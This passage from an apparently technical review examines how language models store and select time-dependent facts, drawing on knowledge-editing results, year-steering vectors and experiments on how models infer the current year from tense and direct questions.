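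One of Huang and colleagues' controls comes closer to testing whether the old answer is preserved. In an edited copy of Llama 3, they placed a vector optimised only for the new answer at the subject's last token. The model then gave the new answer for new dates and for prompts without a date, but it almost always failed on old dates. The date alone wasn't enough to bring back the old answer, so that answer seems to depend on the subject's state. However, a vector built to make one answer very likely might overwhelm the old answer wherever it was stored.

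Some systems store dated facts separately by design. GRACE leaves the model's weights alone and saves each edit in an external list, which it uses when a prompt closely matches a saved one. In Llama 3, it gave both the old and new answers correctly for 93.5% of the TimeConflict facts. With reworded questions, its accuracy was the same as the unedited model's, at 7.5% for new answers and 13.9% for old ones. Separate entries can thus work very well for one wording without giving the model general knowledge of the fact. In *Multi-granularity Temporal Knowledge Editing over Large Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2026) add a small number of parameters tied to both the subject and the time, and report that their method preserves earlier facts.

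*Engram Injection* (2026) tests something closer to a separate time variable, storing dated facts in added parameters and supplying the current time through a separate channel. The method could store the facts but did not reliably select the valid one. Both versions got none right of 62 pairs of questions about the time before and after a change, at an interval excluded from training. With the full history in its prompt, the model got 59 right. A model can evidently hold several dated facts without learning a general rule for choosing among them.

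### Invented facts and collateral damage

ATOKE's invented successors might also cause damage. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, point out that an invented fact can contradict much of what a model has learned. For instance, moving the United Kingdom to Oceania makes a question about the European football championship hard to answer. After they fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B on edits that contradicted common associations, it correctly answered only about 18% of questions about related facts.

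TimeConflict can be used to check whether this explains the loss of old answers, because it also has a version with random successors, such as Thomas Müller as the new mayor of Toronto. With AlphaEdit in Llama 3, accuracy on new answers was 43.6% for the real successors and 16.0% for the random ones. Accuracy on old answers was almost the same, at 49.6% and 48.8%. Implausible facts were harder to write into the model, but they caused no noticeable extra loss of old answers, at least when the edit included the old answer.

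How a model learned its facts also affects how much an edit damages other facts. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) compares two versions of a 12-layer model whose pre-training organised knowledge differently. It used four editing methods to make the same 60 updates to facts that change over time, then counted how many earlier dated facts about the updated person changed and how many facts about other people did. Every method caused 50 to 63% less forgetting in one version than in the other. The same edit can therefore make a person's past and present facts look much more separate in one model than in another.

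### Lost or suppressed?

A wrong answer after an edit doesn't prove that the old fact is gone. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) illustrates this with a model that has a single weight matrix as its store of facts. Training on new facts made it forget old ones, and the researchers split the change in that matrix into two parts:

$$\Delta W = \Delta W\mu\mu^{\top} + \Delta W(I - \mu\mu^{\top})$$

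The vector $\mu$ is a direction that the keys of all the facts share. The first part therefore pushes every fact's hidden state the same way, while the second affects facts individually. At the worst point in training, the model recalled 17% of the old facts, and removing the first part raised this to 100%. After about 1,000 steps, removing it raised recall only from 55% to 91%, so by then the model had lost some facts that this removal could not restore.

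Two other studies find traces of old facts after an update. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), models fine-tuned on a changed fact gave the new answer when asked about it, but sometimes accepted both the old and the new answer when asked to verify them. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) argues that current editing methods may only be able to suppress knowledge, because edits to different facts depend on a shared mechanism in the model's attention.

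If the same is true of ATOKE, the model may still store the fact that Obama was president in 2009 even though it answers "Trump". Nobody seems to have tried to recover the lost office-holders in this way. The experiment would be useful because if an old answer returned only for the right years, that would show that the edit had left its date intact too.

ATOKE also edits in only one direction, adding a later fact and checking the earlier ones. A better test would be to edit only Ronaldo's 2010 club and check his 2020 club, as long as the year came before his name and the edit included no instructions about other years. Researchers could also check 2009 and 2011, using only answers the model got right before the edit. If the answers for those two years changed along with the one for 2010, but the 2020 answer stayed the same, the model would seem to store his years at Real Madrid as one period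 instead of as separate years.

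## Adding a year to hidden states

Fine-tuning can move a model's answers to another year by changing its weights. Steering is meant to do the same while the model runs, without changing the weights. In *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2025) added the hidden states a model computes for a phrase such as "2022" to those it computes for a question with no year. Asked for the current prime minister of Japan, LLaMA 2 7B answered Yoshihide Suga, who left office in 2021. With the states for 2022 added, it answered Fumio Kishida, who was prime minister that year.

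### Making the vector

The researchers run the steering phrase through the model, save its hidden states at a chosen layer, multiply them by a coefficient, and add them at the same layer to the first tokens of the question prompt. For token $i$ at layer $\ell$, with steering phrases $p$ and coefficients $c_p$:

$$\tilde{h}_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell} + \sum_p c_p\, h_i^{\ell}(p)$$

They tried the year alone, the year with some context ("the year is 2021"), and the year minus the word "recent". They also compared adding the states at one layer with adding them at every layer from layer 4 to a later layer. The table gives F1 scores for LLaMA 2 70B on 1,000 questions from TAQA, the dataset Zhao and colleagues used to fine-tune models to a year. The target year is 2021, and the score without steering was 23.9.

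| Steering phrase | One layer: coefficient | One layer: F1 | Several layers: coefficient | Several layers: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The year | 4 | 31.0 | 1 | 33.8 |
| "The year is" and the year | 4 | 30.3 | 1 | 33.3 |
| The year minus "recent" | 4 and −2 | 31.2 | 2 and −1 | 34.5 |

The wording made little difference, and using several layers added about three points. These scores are somewhat optimistic because they come from whichever layers worked best on the same questions.

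Adding the vector at a single layer worked only if the layer was early enough. The useful range was roughly layers 4 to 14 in the 7B and 13B models, and layers 9 to 24 in the 70B model, which has 80 layers. Adding the vector later did not change the model's answer. Govindan and colleagues suggest that later layers only refine the prediction. Another possible explanation is that the vector is added at the start of the prompt, so it can affect the answer only if later tokens attend to it. By the upper layers, those tokens may already hold the information that determines the answer.

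### Heads of government

The researchers built a dataset of heads of government from an existing database of political leaders. It covers more than 175 countries from 1945 to 2020, with 175 undated questions ("Who is the current head of government of...?") and up to 13,125 that include a year. The table compares undated questions, questions that include a year, and undated questions with the "year minus recent" vector added at several layers. The scores are F1 against the answers for the target year.

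| Model | Target year | Undated | Year stated | Undated, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 2010 | 18.4 | 46.2 | 49.0 |
| | 2015 | 28.9 | 53.2 | 54.9 |
| | 2020 | 52.3 | 59.7 | 60.6 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 2010 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 56.1 |
| | 2015 | 32.1 | 53.2 | 61.4 |
| | 2020 | 55.1 | 60.4 | 67.9 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 2010 | 20.0 | 55.6 | 63.1 |
| | 2015 | 33.7 | 58.9 | 63.3 |
| | 2020 | 43.4 | 68.3 | 69.4 |

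The results for 2010 are the most impressive. All three models favoured recent leaders when the question had no year, yet the vector roughly tripled their scores for 2010. In the 70B model, the vector mostly changed which leader the model chose, rather than making it better at naming leaders in general. The score for naming a leader from any year between 1945 and 2020 rose only from 71.4 to 77.5, while the score for 2010 rose from 28% to 81% of that score.

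The vector also beat a stated year in all nine rows, but the comparison is not entirely fair. The researchers searched over many layers for the best vector but used only one prompt format for the stated year. That format put five worked examples before the question, such as the capital of France and the author of *Harry Potter*, each with the words "As of year 2010, the answer is". The answers do not depend on the year, which might encourage a model to ignore it.

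### What the 44% and 16% mean

TAQA is broader and harder, and partial credit for shared words distorts its F1 scores. If the right answer is a date in 2022, almost any date from this century scores about 0.5. To reduce this distortion and save computation, Govindan and colleagues kept only questions on which LLaMA 2 7B scored above 0.5 when asked without a year. This cut the 9,000 test questions to 2,930, and they used the first 1,000 of those.

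These are the scores for 2021 on the filtered sample and the full test set:

| Model and questions | Undated | Year stated | Fine-tuned | Undated, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, filtered | 25.0 | 26.5 | 27.2 | 29.0 |
| 13B, filtered | 20.9 | 23.6 | 28.7 | 25.7 |
| 70B, filtered | 23.9 | 29.7 | 32.9 | 34.5 |
| 7B, full | 10.5 | 12.2 | 12.7 | 13.1 |
| 13B, full | 10.7 | 12.2 | 14.0 | 13.6 |
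| 70B, full | 14.1 | 16.7 | 19.3 | 20.0 |

(An appendix gives 27.4 instead of 28.7 for the fine-tuned 13B model.)

The abstract reports improvements of up to 44% over undated prompts and 16% over prompts that state the year. These are relative gains, and they match the 70B model's results on the filtered questions. The model scored 23.9 with undated prompts, 29.7 with the year stated in the prompt, and 34.5 with the year added to its hidden states, so the gains were 10.6 and 4.8 percentage points. On the full set, the same model gained 5.9 and 3.3 points.

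The filter keeps questions that the 7B model answers well, so this model, the smallest, has the highest undated score on the filtered questions, although the 70B model leads on the full set. Comparisons within a model are therefore more reliable than comparisons between models of different sizes.

On these questions, the vector steered the model to the right period about as well as stating the year did. With the 70B model and the filtered sample, the 2021 score was 36% of the any-year score for undated questions, 51% with the year stated, and 52% with the vector. The vector scored higher because stating the year lowered the any-year score from 65.5 to 57.7, whereas with the vector it was 65.9. The headline 16% therefore mostly reflects the lower any-year score under that particular prompt format.

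The vector's small lead over fine-tuning in the 70B model is also weak evidence. The researchers lacked the resources for full fine-tuning at that size, so they used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. They expect that full fine-tuning would have done better. LoRA raised the score on the full set by 5.2 points, whereas the fine-tuning in *Set the Clock* raised the same model's 2021 score by 9.4 points, from a higher starting point. Scores also depend on how willing the model is to answer. In an earlier version of the paper, Govindan and colleagues report that on the filtered questions for 2022, the 13B model answered "I don't know" 110 times when the questions were undated, 94 times with the vector, and 3 times after fine-tuning.

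Results on newer models were mixed. On the filtered questions for 2021, the best vector raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 18.8 to 28.9, slightly above the 27.0 it scored with the year stated. The best vector raised Qwen2 7B's score only from 20.6 to 21.9, compared with 23.4 with the year stated, and Gemma 2 2B's from 19.1 to 22.7, compared with 23.8. Govindan and colleagues also describe the results of this approach as mixed in their later work on transcoders, where steering individual year features worked less well than ablating them.

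### Periods of text and classification

A vector can also come from the average difference between two bodies of text. Shin, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *TARDIS*, used this to help classifiers trained on one period cope with text from another. For training period $s$ and target period $t$, they averaged the MLP outputs over texts from each period and added a multiple of the difference:

$$v_{s \to t} = \bar{h}_t - \bar{h}_s, \qquad\qquad \tilde{h} = h + \alpha\, v_{s \to t}$$

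Their main model was a 60-million-parameter version of T5 that had already been fine-tuned on each period. It classified papers by which of two AI conferences they appeared at, tweets by whether their author was a Democrat or a Republican, and news articles by which of three outlets published them. Steering improved accuracy by 19.2% for the best combination of years. On average, accuracy rose much less, from 83.8% to 85.9% for conferences, from 69.4% to 71.7% for politicians' parties, and from 78.5% to 79.0% for news outlets.

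The best value of $\alpha$ was positive for the first two tasks but −2 for news, so the news classifier did better when steering moved its hidden states away from the year of the article. According to Shin and colleagues, a positive $\alpha$ helps when the mix of labels changes, for example when one party's tweets become more common in the dataset, because it shifts the classifier towards the more common label. When the vocabulary changes instead, a negative $\alpha$ helps by making new text look more like the text the classifier was trained on.

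They tested the first explanation by taking texts from a single period and removing examples of one label. A positive $\alpha$ still helped, even though the texts did not differ in time. At least part of the gain therefore comes from class proportions that vary by year. Scaled-down vectors also helped with years in between, as Nylund and colleagues' mixed weights did, but gradual changes in label proportions and vocabulary could explain this. None of the tasks required the model to recall a fact for a particular year.

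### Centuries and style

In *Time Travel Engine*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a much longer timescale. They steered four models, each with 8 to 14 billion parameters, between Old English (450–1150), Middle English (1150–1500), Early Modern English (1500–1700) and Modern English, and between four periods of Chinese.

To make a vector for an era, they told the model to answer as someone from that time and gave it tasks such as describing a spring morning or treating a fever. They averaged the hidden states of the answers and subtracted the average for modern answers to the same tasks. One version mixed in averages from real historical texts. Another fitted a smooth curve through the points for the four eras, so that they could also steer the model to times between those eras.

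The vectors clearly change the model's style. With the Early Modern vector, Qwen2.5 14B began its advice on living well with "Thou shalt know thyselfe first". It also predicted held-out historical text better when the vector matched the text's era. Both results could come from a vector that represents spelling, grammar and vocabulary.

An and colleagues also asked the model to name philosophers, inventions and the like, and measured what share came from after the target era. With the curve fitted to the mixed vectors, an average of 26% of the Qwen base model's answers came from after the era and 61% from the era or earlier, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points. With the simplest vector, the figures were 34% and 36%. Anything older than the era counts as correct, so Aristotle would be a valid answer for 1600. The tables compare the steering methods only with each other, so they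 don't show how much any of them improved on the unsteered model.

The researchers tried to separate time from style by rewriting the same sentences in the language of each era, finding the main directions in which their hidden states differed, and removing those directions from the vector. In the Qwen base model, the share of anachronisms fell slightly on average, from 19% to 17% on a different set of questions. In Gemma 2 9B, it rose with all four steering methods, and the Old English and Old Chinese vectors also led the model to use more knowledge from later periods. An and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate when a text was written from how it was written.

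Their claim that models have a chronological structure shared by English and Chinese goes further than this evidence. Any smooth curve fitted through four points is continuous, although the individual answers also lay along a curve when plotted. To transfer vectors between languages, the researchers first rotated one language's vectors to match the other's. A hidden state has thousands of dimensions, which leaves a lot of freedom to find a rotation that aligns so few eras. Even then, Gemma still named things from later periods about half the time. In a test without rotation, an Old English vector made Qwen answer a Chinese prompt in Old English, so the vector evidently encoded the language as well as the period.

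Even a clean version of this result would be little help in working out how a model stores Ronaldo's clubs. An and colleagues note that their curve captures the general character of a period and may smooth over particular events. There is no obvious reason why a direction that runs from Old English to Modern English would distinguish 2010 from 2020.

### Why one vector for everyone is weak evidence about storage

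Of the three studies, only the one on heads of government shows steering clearly changing dated factual answers. The same 2010 vector shifted answers about many countries, though it contained no information about any of them. The model can therefore use a shared time signal, but it may still store its facts with dates.

The vector was the model's own hidden state for "2010", sometimes multiplied by four, and was added at the start of the prompt. Every later token could attend to it much as it would to a written year, so all three hypotheses predict that this method would work, as they do for fine-tuning a model to a year.

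Other results also suggest that the vector works like a written year, though a weak one. When the researchers added a 2022 vector to questions that stated 2015, the score on the 2015 answers stayed at exactly 27.5, so the written year completely overrode the vector.

The undated questions contained no competing year, which may also explain why steering worked even though Niwa and colleagues' average offset had little effect. The vector also came early enough for the model to combine it with the subject as usual.

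A simpler mechanism could produce some of the same results. A 2010 vector might make the names of everyone prominent in 2010 more likely, whatever the question. Gordon Brown would then become more likely relative to Boris Johnson, and Kevin Rudd relative to Scott Morrison, even if the model stored nothing about when each man governed. This is a real possibility because the transcoder study found that year tokens in Gemma activate features for politicians and celebrities.

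### A stricter test

Answers that change in opposite directions would rule out this explanation. Russia provides a natural example. In 2010, Dmitry Medvedev was president and Vladimir Putin was prime minister, and by 2015 they had swapped. Let $m$ be the logit of "Putin" minus the logit of "Medvedev". A vector $v$ that moves the model from 2010 to 2015 should satisfy

$$m_{\text{president}}(h+v) > m_{\text{president}}(h), \qquad m_{\text{PM}}(h+v) < m_{\text{PM}}(h)$$

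An edit that made "Putin" more likely in general would meet the first condition but not the second. The example of players A and B, who swapped clubs, has the same structure. A proper test would need many such pairs.

Researchers should compute the vector from subjects other than the one they are testing. For example, they could average the difference between 2015 and 2010 hidden states over other countries, then add it to the hidden state for an undated question about Russia. If they instead used the state for "2015", they would again be testing whether the model can read a year. They should also choose the layer and coefficient using separate questions, and compare the result with those from adding a random vector of the same length and a vector for a different year.

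Finally, adding a year should not change the model's answers about facts that stay the same over time. A footballer's birthplace is a better control than the capital of France, because it tests the same subject as the changing fact.

| Result | Most natural explanation |
|---|---|
| Opposite changes both come out right, and birthplaces stay the same | The model combines a shared time signal with what it knows about each subject |
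| Both answers move towards the same person or club | The vector favours certain names |
| It works for other politicians but not for footballers | The time signal depends on the relation |
| Birthplaces change too | The vector disturbs recall in general |
| Nothing changes | There is no shared signal at that position, or a later layer needs it in another form |

Even the best result would not settle how the facts are stored, since later layers could still use the added vector to find separate entries for each year. Varying the position where the vector is added would narrow this down. If it worked when added only at the final token, we could conclude, as from Niwa and colleagues' test of the direct route, that the model can use the year without a year-specific state at the subject.

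Apparently nobody has published this full test. Niwa and colleagues come closest on transfer because they estimated their offset from other subjects, but they did not look separately at answers that change in opposite directions, and they did not test unchanging facts.

Govindan and colleagues tested steering on unchanging facts in LLaMA 2 13B. In their table, steering raised the F1 score on TriviaQA, a general quiz, from 43.1 to 49.3. On another set of questions with unchanging answers, the score fell from 35.0 to 21.3, although the paper's text describes an increase. The share of responses that contained the right answer barely changed, from 75.0% to 75.1%. The model seems to have kept these facts but added more words around them, which F1 penalises.

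## Which year does a model assume when none is stated?

Zhao and colleagues found that when a question gave no year, LLaMA 2 70B tended to answer for a time about three years before its training data ended. One possible explanation is that a model has a single representation of the current year and uses it whenever the prompt doesn't give one. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this idea by measuring the assumed current year in two ways, then checking whether the two measures depend on the same mechanism and change together.

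### Two measures of the present

One measure is grammatical. The researchers gave models prompts such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of past verbs ("was", "were") with that of present and future verbs ("is", "are", "will"). They grouped present with future because "In 2025 there is" could continue with "an election scheduled". The *tense year* is the first year $y$ for which the past is less likely:

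$$\min\{\,y : p_y(\text{past}) < p_y(\text{present or future})\,\}$$

For the other measure, the *named year*, the researchers asked the model directly, using ten prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?", and averaged its top answers. Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, got unfinished sentences instead, such as "Today, the year is".

The switch from past to present also appeared with six other templates. Another test put the verb before the year, as in "The mood was celebratory in 2015" and "The mood is celebratory in 2015". Both versions became more probable as the year approached the end of the training data, and then dropped sharply. This is weaker support, because a sentence ending in 2022 may be more probable than one ending in 2030 just because text mentions 2022 more often.

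### Tense and the training cutoff

Across 13 base models with 1 to 20 billion parameters, the tense year differed from the end of the pre-training data by an average of 0.85 years. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to 0.75 years. More than half of the remaining error came from OLMo2-7B, which was off by five years. An existing method based on perplexity had an average error of 2.71 years.

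Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) designed that method in *Dated Data* for a slightly different purpose, to find which version of a source a model fits best. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and looked for the month whose versions a model predicts most easily. That month can be much earlier than the newest text in the model's training data. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but over 80% of its Wikipedia documents were older versions, and the model fitted the versions from mid-2019 best.

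The comparison is unfair to the perplexity method. Five of the 13 models have a cutoff of December 2023, eight months after the last Wikipedia version, so the method could not have dated them correctly. Another five were trained on the Pile, a public text collection whose Wikipedia copy dates from March 2020. The method found exactly that month, but van Adrichem and colleagues count it as a six-month error because they date the end of the Pile to September 2020. If we compare only calendar years, the perplexity method is right for all five of these models and the tense year is right for three.

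*LLMLagBench* (2025), which estimates cutoffs from models' knowledge, reports that models often have several partial cutoffs from different phases of training, so assuming a single cutoff may be too simple.

Still, the tense year was never off by more than two years. It was too early for eight of the 13 models and too late for only one. A likely reason is that past-tense mentions of a year take time to accumulate. People write about a year long before it starts, and for a year or more after it ends, those texts may outnumber the ones that look back on it.

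Word counts from the training data support this kind of explanation. OLMo 2's pre-training has two stages, and van Adrichem and colleagues counted the verbs that follow the exact phrase "In [year] there" in samples of the data from each. The counts switched away from the past tense at 2020 in the first stage and at 2024 in the second. Between the stages, the tense year moved from 2022 to 2024 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 2021 to 2023 for the 1-billion-parameter model. The tense year then stayed roughly the same through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions.

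So a model may not need to store the current year to choose a tense. It could compare the stated year with a stored value for "now", but it could also have learned a tense for each year, much as it learns a capital for each country. In the second case, there would be no value for "now" that a prompt could change.

### A direction that controls tense

To find the mechanism, van Adrichem and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a method introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). Instead of copying a whole hidden state, as ordinary activation patching does, this method learns which part to copy. Here that part was a single direction $d$, a vector of length one. With a base prompt such as "In 1960, there" and a source prompt such as "In 2050, there", the new state is

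$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + d\,d^{\top}(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

The swap replaces the base state's value along $d$ with the source's and changes nothing else. Training adjusts $d$ until the swap makes the model continue with the tense that fits the source year. The researchers trained on 20,480 pairs of prompts with years from 1000 to 4000 and tested on 1,024 others, using only prompts for which OLMo2-7B already chose the right tense.

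One direction at the year's last token was enough to control the tense when they made the swap anywhere from layer 4 to layer 22 of the model's 32 layers. They then ran several controls:

| Change to the experiment | Swaps that produced the source's tense |
|---|---|
| A random direction | 14% in every layer |
| A model with random weights | 0% |
| Source prompts without a number, such as "In summary there" | Mostly close to 0%, with a peak of 46% |
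| Source prompts with a sum, such as "7 * 8 + 1945 is" | 91–100% in layers 1 to 8, 35% by layer 20 |
| Prompts in capital letters | 74% in layer 4, 39% by layer 20 |

A random direction scores 14% because the same tense is correct for both prompts in 14% of pairs. The result for sums means the direction also responds to four-digit numbers that are not dates, at least in the early layers. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that it becomes specific to dates in later layers.

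The contrast between numbers and words is less clear than it looks in the table. The numbers in the sums, such as 1066, 1789 and 2001, would all be past years, so those swaps tested only a change to the past tense. The phrases without numbers all lead to the present tense, so they tested only the opposite change.

A larger limitation is that the test has only two outcomes. A swap succeeds if it puts the year on the right side of the present, so the direction might represent little more than whether a year is past. Ronaldo's 2010 and 2020 are both past, so swapping one for the other shouldn't change the tense, and the experiment can't show whether the direction distinguishes them.

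Learned directions can also exaggerate an effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that when a hidden state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up to roughly the effect of swapping the whole. If swapping a learned direction moves the output by 3 units and swapping the whole state moves it by 1, swapping the rest must move it by about −2. In a small Qwen model that judged film reviews, one direction just before the output had three times the effect of the whole state. Training that rewards a larger effect tends to select such directions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warned of a related problem, in which a swap works through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

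The OLMo experiment has no control that swaps the whole state at the same token. Such a control would help to detect an exaggerated effect. But another test, which involves no learned direction, gave the same location. The researchers used 70 prompts and cancelled attention or MLP outputs at one token, five layers at a time. The tense changed most when they did this in early layers at the year's tokens or in later layers at the final token. This resembles Geva and colleagues' account of factual recall, with the year as the subject and its tense as the attribute.

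### The year a model names

Before post-training, neither of the two OLMo 2 models consistently named one year. After the second stage of pre-training, the smaller model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the prompts, and its top answers had an average probability of only 6%. The larger model's answers averaged 2016. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example requests and answers, both models named 2023 every time, with average probabilities of 60% and 52%.

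Fine-tuning could have this effect by teaching the model to answer such questions consistently or by showing it many examples that mention 2023. To test these explanations separately, van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning of the 1-billion-parameter model without any examples that contained a number of 1000 or more. This model also named the same year whenever it gave one, but that year was 2021, and its average probability was only 19%. When they kept the examples and added a fixed number of years to every date, the named year moved by almost exactly that number. The consistency therefore seems to come from learning to follow instructions, and the particular year mostly from the dates in the examples.

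Van Adrichem and colleagues did not find a single mechanism behind the year a model names. They cancelled parts of OLMo2-7B's computation on four kinds of prompt, such as "What is the current year?" and "Date today:", each in ten versions with examples in front. The tokens and layers that mattered were fairly consistent within each kind of prompt but differed between kinds. Often the first token mattered most, even if it had nothing to do with time. They attribute this to models' tendency to attend heavily to the first token, whatever it is.

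The tasks were bound to differ somewhat, because the prompt in the tense task contains a year and the model produces a verb, while in the other task the model has to produce the year itself. The second prompt therefore has no year token at which to look for a shared mechanism. Different pathways through the network could also still use the same value for "now". A more direct test is to change one measure and see whether the other changes.

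### Trying to change both

The researchers tried three ways of making OLMo2-1B assume a different year. First, they used a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message) containing "The current year is" followed by the target year. For this they used a version of the model that had been fine-tuned with a similar system prompt naming 2023. Second, they fine-tuned the model on examples with shifted dates. Third, they edited the model's weights, using ROME to change its answer to "The current year is" and, separately, MEMIT to change the tense associated with many different years.

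Each cell gives the named year and then the tense year:

| Target year | System prompt | Shifted fine-tuning | Edit to the named year | Edit to tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
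| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

Across the 351 target years from 1900 to 2250, the named year was exactly right in 94.6% of cases with the system prompt, and the tense year in 1.7%. The tense year always fell between 2019 and 2030. Without the special fine-tuning, the named year was exactly right in 50.7% of cases and the tense year in 1.4%.

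Judged by the tense year, shifted fine-tuning seems to do better for 2041 and 2058, coming within one and eight years of the target. But the tense year records only the first switch away from the past. Van Adrichem and colleagues also used cross-entropy to measure how well the tense probabilities for every year from 1900 to 2250 fitted the target. A perfect fit scores 0, and giving both tenses equal probability in every year scores about 0.69. The two fine-tuned models did worse than that, scoring 1.24 and 1.52, so they had not really adopted the new present. The models edited for tense scored between 0.00 and 0.10.

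Each of the two weight edits changed its target and left the other measure almost unchanged. This is good evidence that the named year and the tense year can change independently. It is weaker evidence that the model has no shared value for "now", because each edit trained the model on only one kind of prompt and may have acted after the point where the two mechanisms separate. The researchers don't report applying both edits to the same model. Doing so might move both years even if the mechanisms are unrelated.

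The tense edit's success is consistent with the model having learned a tense for each year. The edit was trained on 80% of the years between the old and new present, plus a sample of other years. A system prompt states only one year, so to work it would need the model to have a stored value for "now" that the prompt could change.

Newer and larger models gave more mixed results. The researchers tried only the system prompt on these, because they lacked the computing power to fine-tune or edit the largest. The figures are the share of the 351 target years that each measure matched exactly:

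| Model | Named year | Tense year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Qwen 3.5 4B and 9B show the same split as OLMo2-1B. In several other models, however, a prompt moved the tense year to the exact target in a quarter to a half of cases, and in two of those models the tense year matched the target more often than the named year did. These results are evidence against the claim that a stated date never shifts the tense year, but they show no steady trend with model size, so we can't use them to predict how a frontier model would behave.

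Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) point out in *The Date You Didn't Set* that many open models come with a chat template, which formats the user's message before the model reads it and automatically adds a date, usually today's. They found that switching between two plausible dates changed whether the answer was correct on a median of 6.6% of test items, even though the right answers didn't depend on the date. Asking such a model an undated question therefore doesn't necessarily test which year it assumes.

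### The present in factual answers

If a model assumes a single current year for all facts, its answers should date from about the same time whatever the topic. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this with 18 recurring facts, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics and the latest Nobel laureate in physics, each phrased in three ways. They used the base and fine-tuned versions of both OLMo 2 models and worked out by hand which years each answer fit.

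The base models gave an answer that was right for 2023, when their training data ended, only 4% of the time. In 81% of cases they gave a real but older answer, and in the other 15% they made one up. The fine-tuned models declined to answer 54% of the questions and gave a current answer to 25%. The years implied by the answers varied from fact to fact in every model, so no single assumed year could explain them. Small models may never have learned the most recent winners, which may explain some of these results. Models are also more likely to give older answers because more text mentions them.

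A second probe replaced the year in the tense prompt with an event, as in "During the Edward Snowden NSA surveillance revelations, there". The 29 prompts covered events from 2010 to 2028. All four models favoured the past tense for every event, even the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles, which had been scheduled years before the training data ended. Either the models did not connect the event to its date, or the phrase "During the..." suggests a story about the past strongly enough to override the date.

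A model may also assume the period most associated with a question's subject instead of using a current year. In *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?*, an informal forum post, GPT-4.1 answered "Yes" to the title question and named Adolf Hitler when asked who ruled Germany on 7 December. Asked whether Germany's rulers on 7 December were Nazis, it gave "yes" a probability of 100%, compared with 20% for 12 December, probably because 7 December is the date of the attack on Pearl Harbor. This evidence comes from a handful of questions that required very short answers, and the post includes few systematic tests.

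The tense direction in OLMo2-7B therefore shows that a model can have a compact signal about years that it uses for grammar, while its factual answers don't all assume the same current year. Grammar is also an easier task, because moving from 1960 to 2050 changes the verb in the same way whatever the sentence is about, so one shared direction is enough. But for players A and B, who swapped clubs, the same change of year must have opposite effects on the answer.

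The two could still be connected in ways these experiments would miss. To check, one could take the model whose tense year was edited to 1988 and ask it who is president of the United States, without giving a date. If it answered "Ronald Reagan", the edit would have changed its factual answers as well as its grammar.
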